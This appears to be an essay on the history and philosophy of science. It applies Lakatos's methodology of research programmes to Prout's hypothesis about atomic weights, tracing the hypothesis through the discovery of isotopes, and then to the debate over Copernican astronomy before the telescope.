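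A smaller unit makes agreement easier. If the permitted weights are multiples of a unit u, every weight lies within u/2 of the nearest multiple, and weights scattered at random lie u/4 away on average. The next table compares these distances with the nine values that Marignac took from Stas's work.

| Unit (hydrogen = 1) | Largest possible miss | Average miss for random weights | Average miss for Stas's nine values |
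|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.194 |
| ½ | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.056 |
| ¼ | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.055 |

Stas's values fit the quarter-unit scarcely better than random numbers would. They fit the half-unit much better than chance, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because Marignac had introduced the half-unit to accommodate chlorine, and chlorine and lead account for three of the nine values. Lead needed a half only because of the formulas then in use. Chemists later doubled its weight from 103.46 to 206.92, which is close to a whole number, but left chlorine's weight unchanged.

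In Lakatos's terms, the change to smaller units was ad hoc because it predicted nothing new. Every whole number is also a multiple of one half, so the half-unit ruled out no weight that Prout's original rule had allowed. It only allowed additional weights, and the quarter-unit allowed still more. Dumas also chose the unit for each element by looking at its measured weight.

Halving the unit also affected the claim about primary matter. A chlorine atom that weighs 35.5 times as much as a hydrogen atom cannot consist entirely of hydrogen atoms, unless combining them changes their weight. The half-unit therefore suggested a particle lighter than hydrogen, which could have led to a new prediction if anyone had said where to look for such a particle.

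### Marignac's reply to Stas

Marignac admired Stas's experiments but thought his conclusion too absolute. His first objection was that Stas had checked his weighings more thoroughly than his methods. If silver nitrate always contained slightly too much of one ingredient, even careful analyses of it would all be wrong by the same amount. Marignac had found that sulphuric acid, which chemists had considered a perfectly stable compound, was stable only with about one per cent of extra water. He also pointed out that molten silver absorbs oxygen, and that nobody had properly checked whether all of it escapes when the metal solidifies.

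Marignac wanted chemists to detect such errors by measuring each weight through several unrelated compounds. Two of Stas's routes gave 107.943 and 107.924 for silver, and Marignac's earlier work on silver salts of organic acids gave 107.968. These values differ by up to 0.044, which is more than the 0.032 between the highest of them and 108, so the objection had some force for silver. It had less for potassium, which was 0.13 from a whole number. Marignac also did not expect more careful repetition to rescue Prout's hypothesis. Stas had taken far greater precautions than Marignac, but his results were on average no closer to the hypothesis.

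He then argued that even if Stas's figures were right, the weights were too close to Prout's for this to be an accident. He compared the hypothesis with the laws relating the volume of a gas to its pressure and temperature. Precise experiments had shown that these laws were inexact, but physicists still regarded them as laws of nature, modified by some disturbing influence. He suggested that whatever had bound the primary matter into atoms might also have affected its weight, so that an atom did not weigh exactly as much as its parts. He offered this only to show that an explanation was possible, and he did not say how large the effect should be for any element.

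His last argument gave up what remained of the whole-number rule. He wrote that the unity of matter would be just as probable if the common unit were a hundredth or a thousandth of a hydrogen atom. If the unit were a thousandth, every atomic weight would fall within 0.0005 of a multiple of it. Stas's own two values for silver differed by 0.019, so no measurement possible in 1860 could have counted against this version.

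### Crookes's proposals

In an 1886 address to the chemistry section of the British Association, the English chemist William Crookes suggested that a measured atomic weight might be an average. Most calcium atoms, for example, would weigh 40, but some would weigh 39 or 41 and a smaller number 38 or 42. A measured weight that was not a whole number would then not count against Prout's hypothesis, because the individual atoms could still have whole-number weights.

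James Clerk Maxwell had argued in 1871 that all hydrogen molecules must be alike, because physicists had the means to separate heavier ones from lighter ones and nobody could do so. Crookes, however, thought that repeated chemical separation might already have sorted atoms by weight. He had put yttria, an oxide of yttrium, through thousands of separations and obtained portions that glowed with different spectra. He took these portions to be groups of yttrium atoms, presumably with different weights.

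Crookes also suggested that helium, then known only from a line in the sun's spectrum, might have half the atomic weight of hydrogen and so be the half-unit. When chemists obtained helium on earth in 1895, they found that its atoms were about four times as heavy as hydrogen's.

These proposals were better than the fractional units because people could work out from them what to look for. Lakatos says that Crookes gave the idea of hidden errors new content, but that his theories of separation were bold but false. Observation did not confirm their new predictions, so they were ad hoc by Lakatos's definition. Physicists later supported the general idea of mixed weights when they found that many elements consist of atoms of different weights, called isotopes, but Crookes's chemical sorting had not shown this.

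In March 1888 Crookes returned to the subject in *Elements and Meta-Elements*, an address he gave as president of the Chemical Society. Lakatos credits him with seeing that the solution required a new boundary between the physical and the chemical (*Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, p. 54, footnote). Lakatos adds that this remained a philosophical anticipation until others turned it into a scientific theory after 1910.

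### The odds against coincidence

In 1880 John Mallet tested Marignac's claim that the near-whole atomic weights could not be an accident. According to Petrosyan, Mallet took the 18 weights he considered most accurate, found that ten were within 0.1 of a whole number, and put the odds of this at 1 in 1,097.8. His figure is correct: a number chosen at random has a probability of 0.2 of falling within 0.1 of a whole number, which gives a probability of 1 in 1,097.8 that at least ten out of 18 will do so.

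In *On the tendency of the atomic weights to approximate to whole numbers* (1901), the physicist Robert Strutt added up the distances between the weights and their nearest whole numbers, a method that did not depend on choosing a cut-off such as 0.1. Petrosyan reports that for the nine most accurate weights, Strutt found a probability of 0.001159 that chance would produce a total that small. With 18 more elements, the probability was 0.00174.

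If each distance is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 0.5, the probability that nine of them add up to s or less, for s between 0.5 and 1, is

P = [(2s)⁹ − 9(2s − 1)⁹] / 9!

A total of 0.98 gives exactly Strutt's 0.001159. The nine weights were therefore about 0.11 from a whole number on average, compared with the 0.25 expected by chance. By the same reasoning, his result for all 27 corresponds to a total of about 4.6, or 0.17 each. The 18 added elements therefore averaged 0.20, and chance alone would produce a total that low about one time in fourteen. Most of the evidence came from the nine best-measured weights.

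Strutt concluded that there was stronger reason to believe "some modification of Prout's law" than to believe in many accepted historical events. His calculation makes it unlikely that the weights fall close to whole numbers by coincidence, but it does not show that hydrogen is the unit, because weights can lie close to whole numbers on a scale based on oxygen without being whole multiples of hydrogen's. Stas had suspected that the accepted weight of hydrogen was wrong by one part in 200. If hydrogen is 1.005 when oxygen is 8, silver at 107.943 weighs only 107.4 times as much as hydrogen.

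Prout had started from the observation that atomic weights lie near whole numbers, so this pattern was not a novel prediction of his hypothesis by the standard of either temporal novelty or use-novelty. The pattern persisted as measurements improved, which gave some support to a looser rule that weights cluster near whole numbers. Frank Clarke, an American chemist who recalculated the atomic weights in 1882, said that he had begun with a strong prejudice against Prout's hypothesis and that the facts had forced him to take it seriously. But the looser rule did not explain why some elements deviated from whole numbers more than others.

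### When the programme degenerated

Lakatos describes Prout's programme as "progressing in an ocean of anomalies" in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (pp. 53–55). In his account, Prout knew about the anomalies and blamed them on impure substances. His followers therefore set out to overthrow the accepted methods of purification, and defeated the theories behind them one after another. Stas grew frustrated and gave up, while Marignac and Crookes carried on. Lakatos concludes that there was never any rational reason to eliminate the programme.

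Lakatos admits in a footnote that this is "rational reconstruction rather than actual history" and that Prout denied there were any anomalies, claiming that chlorine was exactly 36. Several critics have objected to Lakatos correcting his own story in a footnote. Schindler, in *Beyond footnotes*, thinks Lakatos should have put the facts in the main text, but considers the distortion minor. Prout's paper gives some support to the view that it is minor. Prout said that gases still contain water after drying and that his hypothesis could reveal how much, which is close to the strategy of blaming impurities that Lakatos attributes to him.

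Lakatos's account of the later period has more serious faults. He does not name any of the theories of purification that Prout's followers defeated. Stas greatly improved the purification of his materials, but the weights came no closer to Prout's. Lakatos quotes Marignac's doubts about experimental methods but leaves out his expectation that more careful repetition would not help. He also omits the half- and quarter-units, the clearest ad hoc changes in the history.

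By Lakatos's definitions, the programme began to degenerate in the 1840s. Before then, the early data could not test the whole-number rule, but the revision of carbon's atomic weight and the work on water gave the programme real successes. From 1843 its supporters dealt with chlorine by allowing more values for atomic weights, and by 1860 Marignac was defending a version that no measurement could contradict. Lakatos requires every version of a programme to predict something new, and neither change did. Crookes made new predictions in 1886, but those that could be tested failed. The programme was therefore degenerating by the standards of both temporal novelty and use-novelty, because it had no confirmed new prediction of either kind after the 1840s.

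Lakatos seems to accept part of this, since he counts Soddy's later work on Prout's programme among the creative shifts that revive degenerating programmes.

His conclusion that nobody had to abandon the programme is easier to defend than his description of it as progressive. Stas had refuted the exact whole-number rule, but he replaced it with a denial that the weights had any simple relation, which made no new predictions and left the clustering near whole numbers unexplained. Chemists who still believed in a primary matter were therefore not ignoring a better theory, and they had a regularity to explain that their opponents could only call a coincidence.

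## Isotopes and whether Prout's programme recovered

Between about 1910 and 1920, the discovery of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in weight, explained why the atomic weight of chlorine is not a whole number. Lakatos credited the result to Prout's programme, but the scientists responsible were studying radioactivity and electrical discharges in gases, not Prout's hypothesis.

### Elements that chemists could not separate

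In 1906 Bertram Boltwood of Yale discovered a radioactive substance he named ionium. He could not separate its salts from those of thorium once they had mixed. Aston (1922), in *Isotopes*, recounts that two chemists in Berlin then spent years on the problem without any success, although radioactivity let them detect far smaller changes in a mixture than chemists could in Crookes's day.

Chemists found more such pairs, and in 1910 Frederick Soddy, a chemist at Glasgow, saw that if atoms of different weights can be chemically identical, the atomic weight of an ordinary element such as chlorine might be only an average, as Crookes had supposed. The lack of simple numerical relations among the atomic weights would then be "a matter of course rather than one of surprise". Soddy also saw that if the atoms had been mixed in the same proportions from the start, no later chemical process could change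 those proportions, so every sample would give the same average and nobody need have noticed the mixture.

By 1913 Soddy and others had worked out how radioactive decay changes an element's place in the periodic table. An atom that emits an alpha particle, which is a helium nucleus, moves back two places and loses four units of weight. An atom that emits a beta particle, which is an electron, moves forward one place and keeps almost all its weight. Emitting one alpha particle and two beta particles therefore returns an atom to its original place, four units lighter. Uranium of weight 238 becomes uranium of weight 234 in this way. Soddy (1913), in *Radioactivity*, counted more than forty radioactive elements in only ten places of the table, and called those that share a place isotopes, from the Greek for "same place".

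Rutherford's theory of the nucleus suggested why isotopes of an element can differ in weight but behave alike chemically. The net charge on an atom's nucleus fixes the number of electrons around it, and those electrons determine the atom's chemical behaviour. Soddy (1913), in *Intra-atomic Charge*, proposed that the nuclei of isotopes have the same net charge but contain different amounts of positive and negative electricity, so their weights can differ.

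### Lead from radioactive ores

The rules led to a prediction that chemists could test with a balance. Radium has an atomic weight of 226 and loses five alpha particles before it becomes stable, so the final product should have an atomic weight of 206. Thorium, at 232, loses six and should end at 208. Both products occupy lead's place in the periodic table, but ordinary lead has an atomic weight of about 207.2. Soddy published the figure of 206 early in 1913, before anyone had measured the atomic weight of lead from a radioactive ore.

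Kasimir Fajans, who had reached the same rules independently, sent his pupil Max Lembert to Harvard to work with Theodore Richards, the leading American authority on atomic weights. For *The Atomic Weight of Lead of Radioactive Origin* (1914), Richards and Lembert prepared very pure lead chloride from each source of lead, precipitated the chlorine with silver nitrate, and weighed the silver required and the precipitate. Common lead gave 207.15. Lead from five radioactive ores gave values between 206.40 and 206.86, and further purification did not change them. Other samples came closer to the predictions. Aston lists 206.08 for lead from a Norwegian uranium mineral, 206.05 from a very pure East African one, and 207.9 from a Norwegian thorium mineral.

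Richards had been looking for variations of this kind since the 1880s. He had compared copper from Germany with copper from Lake Superior, and calcium from Vermont with calcium from Italy, and a colleague had tested iron from a meteorite. None differed from the ordinary element. Lead varies because different ores produce different isotopes. Chlorine is almost exactly the same mixture of isotopes everywhere, so comparing samples would not have shown Richards that it was a mixture.

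### Aston's whole-number rule

Testing whether chlorine was a mixture required weighing its atoms separately. At Cambridge, the physicist J. J. Thomson and his assistant Francis Aston used electric and magnetic fields to deflect beams of charged atoms. In 1912 they found that neon, with an atomic weight of 20.2, left two traces, at roughly 20 and 22. Aston tried to separate the two kinds by diffusion, since lighter atoms diffuse slightly faster. After many thousands of operations, the densities of the lightest and heaviest portions differed by only 0.7 per cent.

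In 1919 Aston built a more accurate instrument, the mass spectrograph, which he describes in *Isotopes and Atomic Weights*. Two slits narrow the beam of charged atoms, and an electric field spreads it out. A magnetic field then bends the beam back, so atoms with the same ratio of mass to charge meet at one line on a photographic plate. Aston measured unknown lines against those of known substances, such as carbon and oxygen. Neon gave 20.00 and 22.00, accurate to one part in a thousand.

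Chlorine gave strong lines at 35, 36, 37 and 38, and nothing at 35.46, its accepted atomic weight. The lines at 36 and 38 came from molecules of hydrogen chloride, which left two kinds of chlorine atom, weighing 35 and 37. According to Aston (1919), in *The Constitution of the Elements*, the lighter line of each pair was three or four times as strong as the heavier. Three light atoms to every heavy one would give an average of 35.5, and four would give 35.4, so the chemists' figure lay between them. With modern values, on a scale where the commonest carbon atom weighs exactly 12, the calculation is:

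0.7576 × 34.969 + 0.2424 × 36.966 = 35.45

The first number in each product is the proportion of that isotope in natural chlorine, and the second is its weight. No single chlorine atom weighs 35.45. Stas had therefore measured chlorine correctly, and the half-unit that Marignac and Dumas had introduced to accommodate chlorine's weight did not correspond to anything in the atom.

By December 1919 Aston had measured more than forty atomic and molecular masses, and all were whole numbers on a scale where oxygen was 16. *Making isotopes matter* (Hughes 2009) shows that this surprised Aston. He had built the instrument to settle the question of neon, and told a friend that the further results had left him "in a state of wild excitement". Thomson told the Cambridge laboratory early in 1920 that he did not believe the chlorine result. But Aston found whole numbers for one element after another,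 to within about one part in a thousand, with the exception of hydrogen, at 1.008.

### Why hydrogen does not fit

If heavier atoms consisted of hydrogen and weighed as much as their parts, hydrogen would not be an exception to the whole-number rule. On the modern scale, four hydrogen atoms weigh 4.031 and one helium atom weighs 4.003, about 0.7 per cent less. By Einstein's equation E = mc², the difference corresponds to the energy released when hydrogen turns into helium. This is close to the energy needed to pull the helium nucleus apart, called its binding energy. Aston calculated that converting the hydrogen in nine cubic centimetres of water into helium would release about 200,000 kilowatt-hours, and thought this process could account for the sun's heat.

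The same effect explains why the weights of other atoms are so close to whole numbers. Thirty-five hydrogen atoms weigh 35.27, while the lighter kind of chlorine atom weighs 34.97, a loss of about 0.9 per cent. The loss for oxygen is about 0.8 per cent. Because these losses are similar, a scale that sets oxygen at 16 brings most other atoms near to whole numbers and leaves hydrogen, which has lost nothing, slightly too heavy. Measured in hydrogen atoms, as Prout's rule requires, the lighter chlorine atom weighs 34.70, which is not close to a whole number.

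Marignac's guess that binding might change the weight of the primary matter was therefore broadly right, but most of the half-unit in chlorine's atomic weight came from isotopes, which he had not considered.

### Which of Prout's claims survived

In the early 1920s physicists thought that nuclei consisted of protons, which are hydrogen nuclei, and electrons. On this view, an atom of the lighter kind of chlorine had 35 protons and 18 electrons in its nucleus and 17 more electrons outside, the same parts as 35 hydrogen atoms. In *Isotopes*, Aston restated Prout's theory as the claim that every mass is a whole multiple of the mass of a hydrogen atom, and added that "we know it to be false". Only the claim that the weights add up had failed, since the parts still appeared to come from hydrogen.

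That changed in 1932, when James Chadwick discovered the neutron, a particle slightly heavier than a hydrogen atom and with no charge. Physicists now describe the same chlorine nucleus as 17 protons and 18 neutrons. A free neutron decays into a proton, an electron and a third particle, but it does not contain these particles before it decays, so more than half of that nucleus is not hydrogen.

| Claim | In 1922 | After the neutron |
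|---|---|---|
| The atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's | False | False |
| The weight of every single atom is a whole multiple of hydrogen's | False, though nearly all are close to whole numbers when oxygen is 16 | False; the whole number is a count of protons and neutrons |
| Everything in an atom comes from hydrogen | Accepted | False |
| All elements share the same few constituents | Accepted | Accepted |

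The first and third claims are Prout's. The second is the version that Crookes's talk of averages made possible. The fourth is the general belief in the unity of matter that Marignac had retreated to.

### Whether it was still the same programme

Lakatos's case for a recovery is stronger than the table may suggest. Prout's hypothesis implies whole-number atomic weights for the elements only if all atoms of an element weigh the same, as John Dalton had assumed in his atomic theory of 1803. When careful measurements gave fractions, chemists had to give up either Prout's hypothesis or Dalton's assumption. They kept Dalton's, and Aston judged the choice to have been "as wise in principle as it was wrong in fact", because a chemist could do nothing with a mixture of atoms that behaved identically. In Lakatos's terms, Dalton's assumption belonged to the protective belt of Prout's programme, so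 the discovery of isotopes corrected the belt and, for the time being, left the hard core unchanged.

The correction led to a new prediction, that single atoms have whole-number weights even in elements with fractional atomic weights. Crookes had assumed that single atoms have whole-number weights, but nobody knew whether this was true of those elements until Aston's measurements confirmed it. On page 54 of *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos quotes Soddy's later verdict that Prout's hypothesis had become "the corner-stone of modern theories of the structure of atoms". Soddy's book appeared in 1932, the year the neutron was discovered.

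Other evidence suggests that the isotope theory was a different theory with a similar slogan. Lakatos attributed to Prout's programme a plan to overthrow the accepted methods of purification, but that plan could not have explained chlorine's fractional weight. The chlorine was pure by every chemical test, and better purification would only have given 35.45 more exactly. Lakatos admits that the solution required people to "stretch" the idea of a pure element, and that this changed the programme itself.

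Hughes adds a historical reason for doubt. In his account, Soddy developed isotopes to explain puzzles in radiochemistry, then linked them to neon to make them more plausible. Aston's 1922 book gave isotopes a history beginning with Prout, but his 1919 announcement of the whole-number results does not mention Prout. This is a weaker reason for doubt than the change of plan, since Lakatos defines a programme by its content, and scientists can contribute to one without knowing its history.

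Whether Prout's programme recovered depends on what counts as its hard core. His papers supply two candidates, the whole-number rule and the claim that atoms consist of hydrogen. The whole-number rule never returned in the form he gave it. The claim about hydrogen did return, with better evidence than before, and lasted until 1932. On that narrower core, the programme recovered for about a decade before a better theory superseded it. If the core is reduced to the belief that all elements share common constituents, the recovery was permanent, but that core also includes theories Prout did not hold, such as Marignac's suggestion of a unit a thousand times lighter than hydrogen.

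### Who produced the result

Even if this was a recovery, Prout's supporters did not bring it about. Lakatos concedes on the same page that the decisive step was "only a side-result" of progress in a distant programme. He says that the Proutians, without this stimulus, never thought of building powerful centrifuges to separate elements.

Maxwell, an opponent, had at least thought of physical separation, but he applied the idea to hydrogen, which is almost entirely a single isotope. Supporters of Prout could have tried the same test on chlorine, but Aston's difficulties with neon suggest they would probably have found nothing with the equipment of the time.

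Neither the study of radioactive elements nor experiments with beams of charged atoms required anyone to believe that atoms were made of hydrogen in order to reveal isotopes. If every chemist had abandoned Prout's hypothesis in 1860, Boltwood would still have failed to separate ionium from thorium, and Aston would still have had reason to put chlorine into his spectrograph. Aston thought that beams of charged atoms would eventually have revealed isotopes even if no radioactive elements existed, though progress would have been very slow.

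The persistence of Prout's supporters did help produce precise atomic weights. Prout's rule gave Dumas, Marignac and Stas a reason to measure more accurately than ordinary analysis required, and Richards improved on their methods. The lead test depended on this precision, because the largest difference in atomic weight Richards and Lembert found was under 0.4 per cent. Richards (1919) pointed out in *Atomic Weights* that researchers all over the world had asked atomic-weight chemists to decide the matter when the new theory reached a crucial stage.

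Petrosyan is less favourable, arguing that isotopes made most of Richards's work a minor achievement, because beyond a certain point greater precision could reveal nothing fundamental. Soddy had been harsher still. In a passage quoted by Lakatos, he compared the old results to the average weight of "a collection of bottles, some of them full" and some more or less empty. The comparison is fair for most elements, but lead's average weight differed from one ore to another, which was the evidence the theory needed.

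However, chemists could measure atomic weights precisely without believing Prout's hypothesis. Stas published his best-known measurements as evidence against it, and Richards said that his work began from a desire to understand matter and its relation to energy.

Prout's supporters also kept attention on the fractional weights as a puzzle to explain. *Elements and Atoms* notes that the idea of unequal atoms within one element had come up occasionally before radioactivity, including from Crookes and in an 1897 address by William Ramsay. This may have helped chemists see quickly what isotopes explained, but probably only a little, because anyone who read a list of atomic weights could see the puzzle.

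## Copernican astronomy before the telescope

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus, a church canon in Prussia, published a book arguing that the earth spins once a day and circles the sun once a year. According to *The Case Against Copernicus* (Danielson and Graney 2014), no more than a dozen serious astronomers had accepted a moving earth by 1600. Johannes Kepler and Galileo Galilei were among them. Outsiders had explained Prout's fractional weights, but Copernicans themselves made many of the discoveries that later won the argument for their theory. Lakatos and Zahar argued in "Why Did Copernicus's Research Programme Supersede Ptolemy's?" (*Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, pp. 168–192) that Copernicans had good reasons for their view long before those discoveries.

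### Three arrangements of the planets

The planets usually drift eastward against the stars, but each sometimes stops, moves westward for weeks or months, and then moves eastward again. Astronomers call this westward movement retrograde motion. Mars moves this way around opposition, when it is opposite the sun in the sky and at its brightest.

Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century, placed a motionless earth near the centre of the universe. In his system each planet moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels round a large circle, the deferent. The planet appears to move backwards while it is on the inner part of its epicycle. To get the speeds right, Ptolemy put the earth slightly off centre and let the epicycle's centre move at a steady rate as seen from another off-centre point, the equant. The system predicted planetary positions to within a few degrees,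 and *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside* notes that planetariums still use it to generate the planets' motions.

Copernicus made the earth one of the planets and had them all circle the sun. In this system, Mars only seems to go backwards when the faster earth overtakes it. The earth's single yearly motion replaces a large epicycle for each of the five known planets. Copernicus also replaced the equant with small extra circles, because he held to the old principle that heavenly bodies move only in uniform circular motions or combinations of them.

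In 1588 the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe published a compromise in which the earth stands still, the sun and moon circle it, and the other planets circle the sun. At any moment the earth, sun and planets have the same positions relative to one another as in Copernicus's system, so astronomers cannot tell which system is right by observing the planets' positions.

### Objections to a moving earth

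If the earth circles the sun, the nearer stars should shift slightly during the year, an effect called annual parallax. Copernicus knew that nobody had seen such a shift and concluded that the stars must be extremely far away. Tycho searched for it repeatedly with the best instruments in Europe and found nothing.

He then worked out how large such distant stars would have to be. *Tycho Brahe's Critique of Copernicus and the Copernican System* (Blair 1990) quotes his figures. A star of middling brightness looked about one minute of arc (a sixtieth of a degree) wide. Tycho put the Copernican stars at least 7,850,000 earth radii away, and at that distance such a star would be about 2,284 earth radii across. This was the width of the earth's orbit, by the distances astronomers then accepted. The brightest stars looked two or three times wider.

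Danielson and Graney explain that the apparent widths of stars are an illusion that arises when light passes through a small opening such as the pupil of the eye. Nobody had a full theory of this until the nineteenth century. One Copernican, Christoph Rothmann, answered Tycho that a vast universe suited an infinite Creator, a claim astronomers had no way to check. But the claim that the stars were very distant could be tested, because good enough instruments should eventually detect a shift in their apparent positions, as Friedrich Bessel did in 1838.

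Tycho also thought the earth too heavy and sluggish to move, and he cited the Bible against its motion. He argued that on a spinning earth, a lead ball dropped from a tower would not land at the tower's foot, and a cannon would fire farther in one direction than in the other. These arguments were not new, and they assumed that a falling ball does not keep the motion it shared with the tower. Copernicans had no developed theory of motion with which to answer them.

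Tycho's argument from comets was weaker. Two comets had passed nearly opposite the sun without moving backwards, and he took this as proof that the earth does not circle the sun. Blair points out that in Tycho's system comets circle the sun while the sun circles the earth, so the two comets should have moved backwards in his system too.

Tycho tried to decide between Copernicus's system and Ptolemy's by direct measurement. In Copernicus's system Mars at opposition is nearer to the earth than the sun is, while in Ptolemy's it is always farther away. Tycho therefore tried to measure how much Mars shifts against the stars as the observer's viewpoint changes during the night. In 1584 he wrote that Mars shifted less than the sun, which counted against Copernicus. By 1588 his own new system also required Mars to come nearer than the sun, and he reported the opposite result from the same observations.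 Neither report was reliable, because he assumed a shift of nearly three minutes of arc for the sun, when the real figure is under nine seconds.

Copernicus's system did not predict positions much better than Ptolemy's. Lakatos and Zahar cite the historian Owen Gingerich, who found that Ptolemy's positions for Mars were sometimes wrong by nearly five degrees and that Copernicus's were nearly as bad. Copernicus's theory did come much closer to the moon's apparent width, which Ptolemy's theory implied should sometimes be twice what we see. The finished system was no simpler than Ptolemy's. Blair says that it used no fewer circles, and Lakatos and Zahar call the balance of simplicity "roughly even" (p. 174).

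### Two verdicts on the same programme

Lakatos and Zahar first apply temporal novelty, which requires a theory to predict facts that nobody has yet observed. Copernicus's theory implied two such facts, annual parallax and the phases of Venus. In Ptolemy's system, Venus stays between the earth and the sun, so its sunlit side always faces mostly away from us. In Copernicus's system, it also passes behind the sun, where we should see it almost fully lit. Both predictions about Venus assume that it shines by reflected sunlight, as *Venus Phases in Ptolemaic and Copernican systems* makes clear.

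Galileo's telescope showed Venus's full range of phases. *Galileo could have simulated his early data on the phases of Venus* reports that Benedetto Castelli wrote to Galileo on 5 December 1610, suggesting that he look for the phases. According to *The phases of Venus*, Galileo announced the discovery in an anagram six days later and gave the solution on 1 January 1611. Lakatos and Zahar wrongly date the discovery to 1616 and conclude that the Copernican programme had no new fact to its credit before then (p. 184). With the correct date, the programme went 67 years without a confirmed new prediction, not 73.

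That is a long time, but it does not show that the programme was degenerating in the way Prout's was after 1843. Nobody could test the prediction about Venus without a telescope. The search for parallax had failed, but Copernicus had said from the start that the stars were too distant for the shift to be visible, so his followers did not have to invent that explanation later. Lakatos and Zahar call the programme "certainly theoretically progressive" throughout. By this standard, it resembles a young programme whose predictions are still untested.

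The two authors found the late date unwelcome, since it implied that Kepler and Galileo had chosen their side without empirical support. They therefore turned to Zahar's standard of use-novelty, which gives a theory credit for known facts that it yields without adjustment. On pages 185 to 187 they list facts that follow from a rough model in which the planets move in plain circles round the sun:

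- The planets sometimes stop and move backwards, and their brightness varies.
- Venus and Mercury never appear far from the sun.
- The motion of every planet, as seen from the earth, includes a component that matches the sun's yearly motion.
- A planet that can appear at any angle from the sun takes more than a year to go from one retrograde motion to the next.

Ptolemy could account for such facts only by building them in. By this standard Copernicus's programme had strong support in 1543.

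They judged Ptolemy's programme to be the degenerating one. They argued that geocentric astronomers since the fourth century BC had repeatedly changed their theory to deal with known anomalies, without predicting anything new, and that the equant broke the programme's own rule of uniform circular motion (p. 181). Both charges are somewhat overstated. Blair shows that Copernicus's extra circles reproduced almost the same uneven motion as the equant, so he followed the rule more in form than in substance. And geocentric astronomy did imply at least one fact that nobody had observed: Mars should look slightly less than full on either side of opposition, with the lit part growing beforehand and shrinking afterwards. Telescopes later showed that it does.

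### Working out a planet's year and its distance

The oppositions of Mars come about 780 days apart. In that time the earth goes round the sun 780/365.25 = 2.1355 times. If it has gained exactly one lap on Mars, then Mars has gone round 1.1355 times, and one circuit takes 780/1.1355 = 687 days. In general, if t is the interval between oppositions and T is the planet's own year,

1/T = 1/365.25 − 1/t

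The left-hand side must be positive, so t is longer than a year for every planet outside the earth's orbit. This matches observation, as the table below shows. For Venus and Mercury, which overtake the earth, the minus sign becomes a plus, and t is the interval between one overtaking and the next.

Venus never appears more than about 46° from the sun. When it reaches that limit, the line of sight from the earth just touches Venus's orbit and so meets the line from the sun to Venus at a right angle. The distance from the earth to the sun is the longest side of the resulting triangle, so if that distance is 1, Venus is sin 46° = 0.72 from the sun.

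Finding an outer planet's distance requires a different observation. About 106 days after opposition, Mars stands at a right angle to the sun in the sky. By then the earth has gained 106/780 of a lap on Mars, or 48.9°, so Mars is 1/cos 48.9° = 1.52 times as far from the sun as the earth is. The table gives rounded results for all five planets, assuming circular orbits.

| Planet | Interval t (days) | Own year T | Distance from the sun (earth = 1) | Length of the backward movement |
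|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 116 | 88 days | 0.39 | 14° |
| Venus | 584 | 225 days | 0.72 | 16° |
| Mars | 780 | 687 days | 1.52 | 16° |
| Jupiter | 399 | 12 years | 5.2 | 10° |
| Saturn | 378 | 29 years | 9.5 | 7° |

Astronomers calculate the 687 days and the 0.72 from observations, so these figures are not predictions. The connections between the columns count in the theory's favour. For example, the years and distances determine how far each planet appears to move backwards.

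Ptolemy had the same observations. In his system Mars takes 687 days to go round its deferent and 780 days to go round its epicycle, and he took both figures from observation. His theory gives no reason why 1/687 + 1/780 = 1/365.25. He had to stipulate that for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn the line from the centre of the epicycle to the planet stays parallel to the line from the earth to the sun, and that for Venus and Mercury the centre of the epicycle stays in line with the sun. Although Tycho rejected a moving earth, he complained in a letter of 1588 that nothing explained these ties to the sun.

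From the 46° limit, Ptolemy also obtained 0.72, as the ratio of the radius of Venus's epicycle to that of its deferent. This ratio did not determine the planet's distance, because doubling both circles would leave every observed position unchanged. Lakatos and Zahar note that his followers could obtain distances only by adding a further assumption (p. 187).

### Thomason's objections and Crupi's test

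To show the force of such facts, Lakatos and Zahar imagine two astronomers under cloudy Polish skies who know only that the sun and planets move periodically. One proposes plain circles round the sun and the other plain circles round the earth. They then hear from the Mediterranean that the planets show retrograde motion, which confirms the first model and refutes the second.

The philosopher Neil Thomason objected in 1992 that this is fiction. The second astronomer's model is closer to the earliest Greek theories than to Ptolemy's, which already accounted for retrograde motion. The real Copernicus set out to explain retrograde motion, which had been a dominant problem in astronomy for centuries. In Zahar's original wording, a fact is novel only if it played no part in designing the theory, so retrograde motion should not count. Thomason did accept the relative lengths of the backward movements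 as novel, because they had not seemed relevant to the layout of the universe. He also complained that Lakatos and Zahar had ignored Tycho and had not looked for facts that would be novel for a theory with a stationary earth.

Ronald Pine supplies such a fact in *Lakatos, Parameter Determination, and the End of Infallibilism* by adding to the story a third astronomer, who looks for parallax for six months and finds none. The theory of a stationary earth predicted that result as directly as Copernicus's model predicted retrograde motion.

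Vincenzo Crupi defends Lakatos and Zahar in a chapter of *Proofs and Research Programmes* (2025), a collection edited by Roman Frigg and colleagues. He drops the question of what Copernicus had in mind and proposes a test that depends only on logic. An observed fact F strongly supports a theory if it meets three conditions:

1. F follows from the theory together with some other observed fact, E.
2. F does not follow from the theory alone.
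3. E and F are logically independent.

A theory that passes the test connects two facts that would otherwise be unrelated. Crupi applies the test to each side's core claims, leaving out the detailed circles and numbers. The core Copernican claims are that the sun and stars are at rest, the earth spins, and the planets, including the earth, circle the sun in order of increasing period. The core claims of the geocentric side are that the earth is at rest and everything else moves around it, the planets by a combination of a few circular motions.

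He lists nine facts that meet the conditions for Copernicus's system but not for the geocentric core. One is that Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the sun. Each passes the sun at intervals of less than a year, so in Copernicus's system both must lie inside the earth's orbit, where a planet can't appear opposite the sun. Another is that Mars, Jupiter and Saturn always move backwards at opposition. Each can be seen at a right angle to the sun, so each must lie outside the earth's orbit, and the earth overtakes it at opposition. A third is that the backward movement is longest for Mars and shortest for Saturn. A complete Ptolemaic model also yields these facts, but only because its builders chose the numbers to fit, which violates the second condition.

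This answers Thomason's point about what Copernicus set out to explain, since if the core implies the connection, it does so whatever Copernicus intended. But the total of nine is less impressive than it looks, because two pairs on the list are the same connection used in both directions, with the frequency of retrograde motions derived from the frequency of conjunctions and vice versa.

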